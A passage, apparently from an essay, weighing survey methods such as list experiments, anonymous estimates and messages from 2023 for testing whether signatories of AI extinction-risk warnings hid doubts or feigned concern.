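Signatories would have to search their own accounts for messages from before ChatGPT's release, and those who found flattering ones would be the most eager to share them. A historian could reduce this bias by choosing signatories at random, agreeing on the search terms in advance and asking for every message that mentions the subject, including jokes and dismissals.

Refusals would still leave a wide range of possible answers. If 40 of 100 signatories agreed and 20 of them had confided a worry before ChatGPT, the share of all 100 who had done so could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Some of those 20 might also have voiced the worry in public, and so would not have been hiding it.

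Messages could also show when and why someone changed their mind. A researcher who first sounded alarmed in March 2023, when writing to a friend about a problem GPT-4 had solved, was probably reacting to the system. A message saying "If Geoff is worried, maybe I should be" would be equally clear evidence of social proof. Most people don't explain their reasons this clearly, and they may also adjust what they say to suit the friend they are writing to, exaggerating a worry to one and playing it down to another.

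### Doubts hidden among worried colleagues

All of these methods could also reveal hidden doubts at nonprofits founded to prevent extinction and at AI companies whose leaders have signed warnings.

The sensitive statement in a list experiment should express doubt, for example "I think my colleagues exaggerate the risk of extinction". Undercounting would then make hidden doubts harder to find, so a positive result would be more convincing. If the statement were instead "I worry that AI will cause human extinction", undercounting would lower the estimate and make it seem that employees were faking their concern.

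The same problem affects the general evidence on exaggeration. In the 68 cases where Blair and colleagues expected people to overstate something, direct answers exceeded the list estimates by an average of 12 points, three times the average gap where they expected people to understate something. People may be more willing to feign an approved view than to deny a disapproved one. But undercounting would produce the same difference, because it lowers the list estimates, which makes exaggeration look larger and concealment look smaller.

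A single organization is usually too small for a list experiment. Even if all 1,000 employees of a company took part, the standard error would be more than 6 percentage points. It would be more practical to ask a random half of the staff for their estimates of the risk anonymously and the other half under their own names. Another practical test would be to tell some employees how many colleagues had put the risk below 1 percent and see whether they became more willing to disagree in meetings. Employees would have to trust that their managers could not see the anonymous answers, so an outside team should run the test.

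Evidence of doubts that people hid in 2023 would also have to come from that time. A signatory who gave a very low estimate in an anonymous survey that autumn may have signed under pressure, or may have read the sentence as loosely as Schneier did. A message from May 2023 such as "I don't buy this, but everyone on my team is signing" would distinguish the two.
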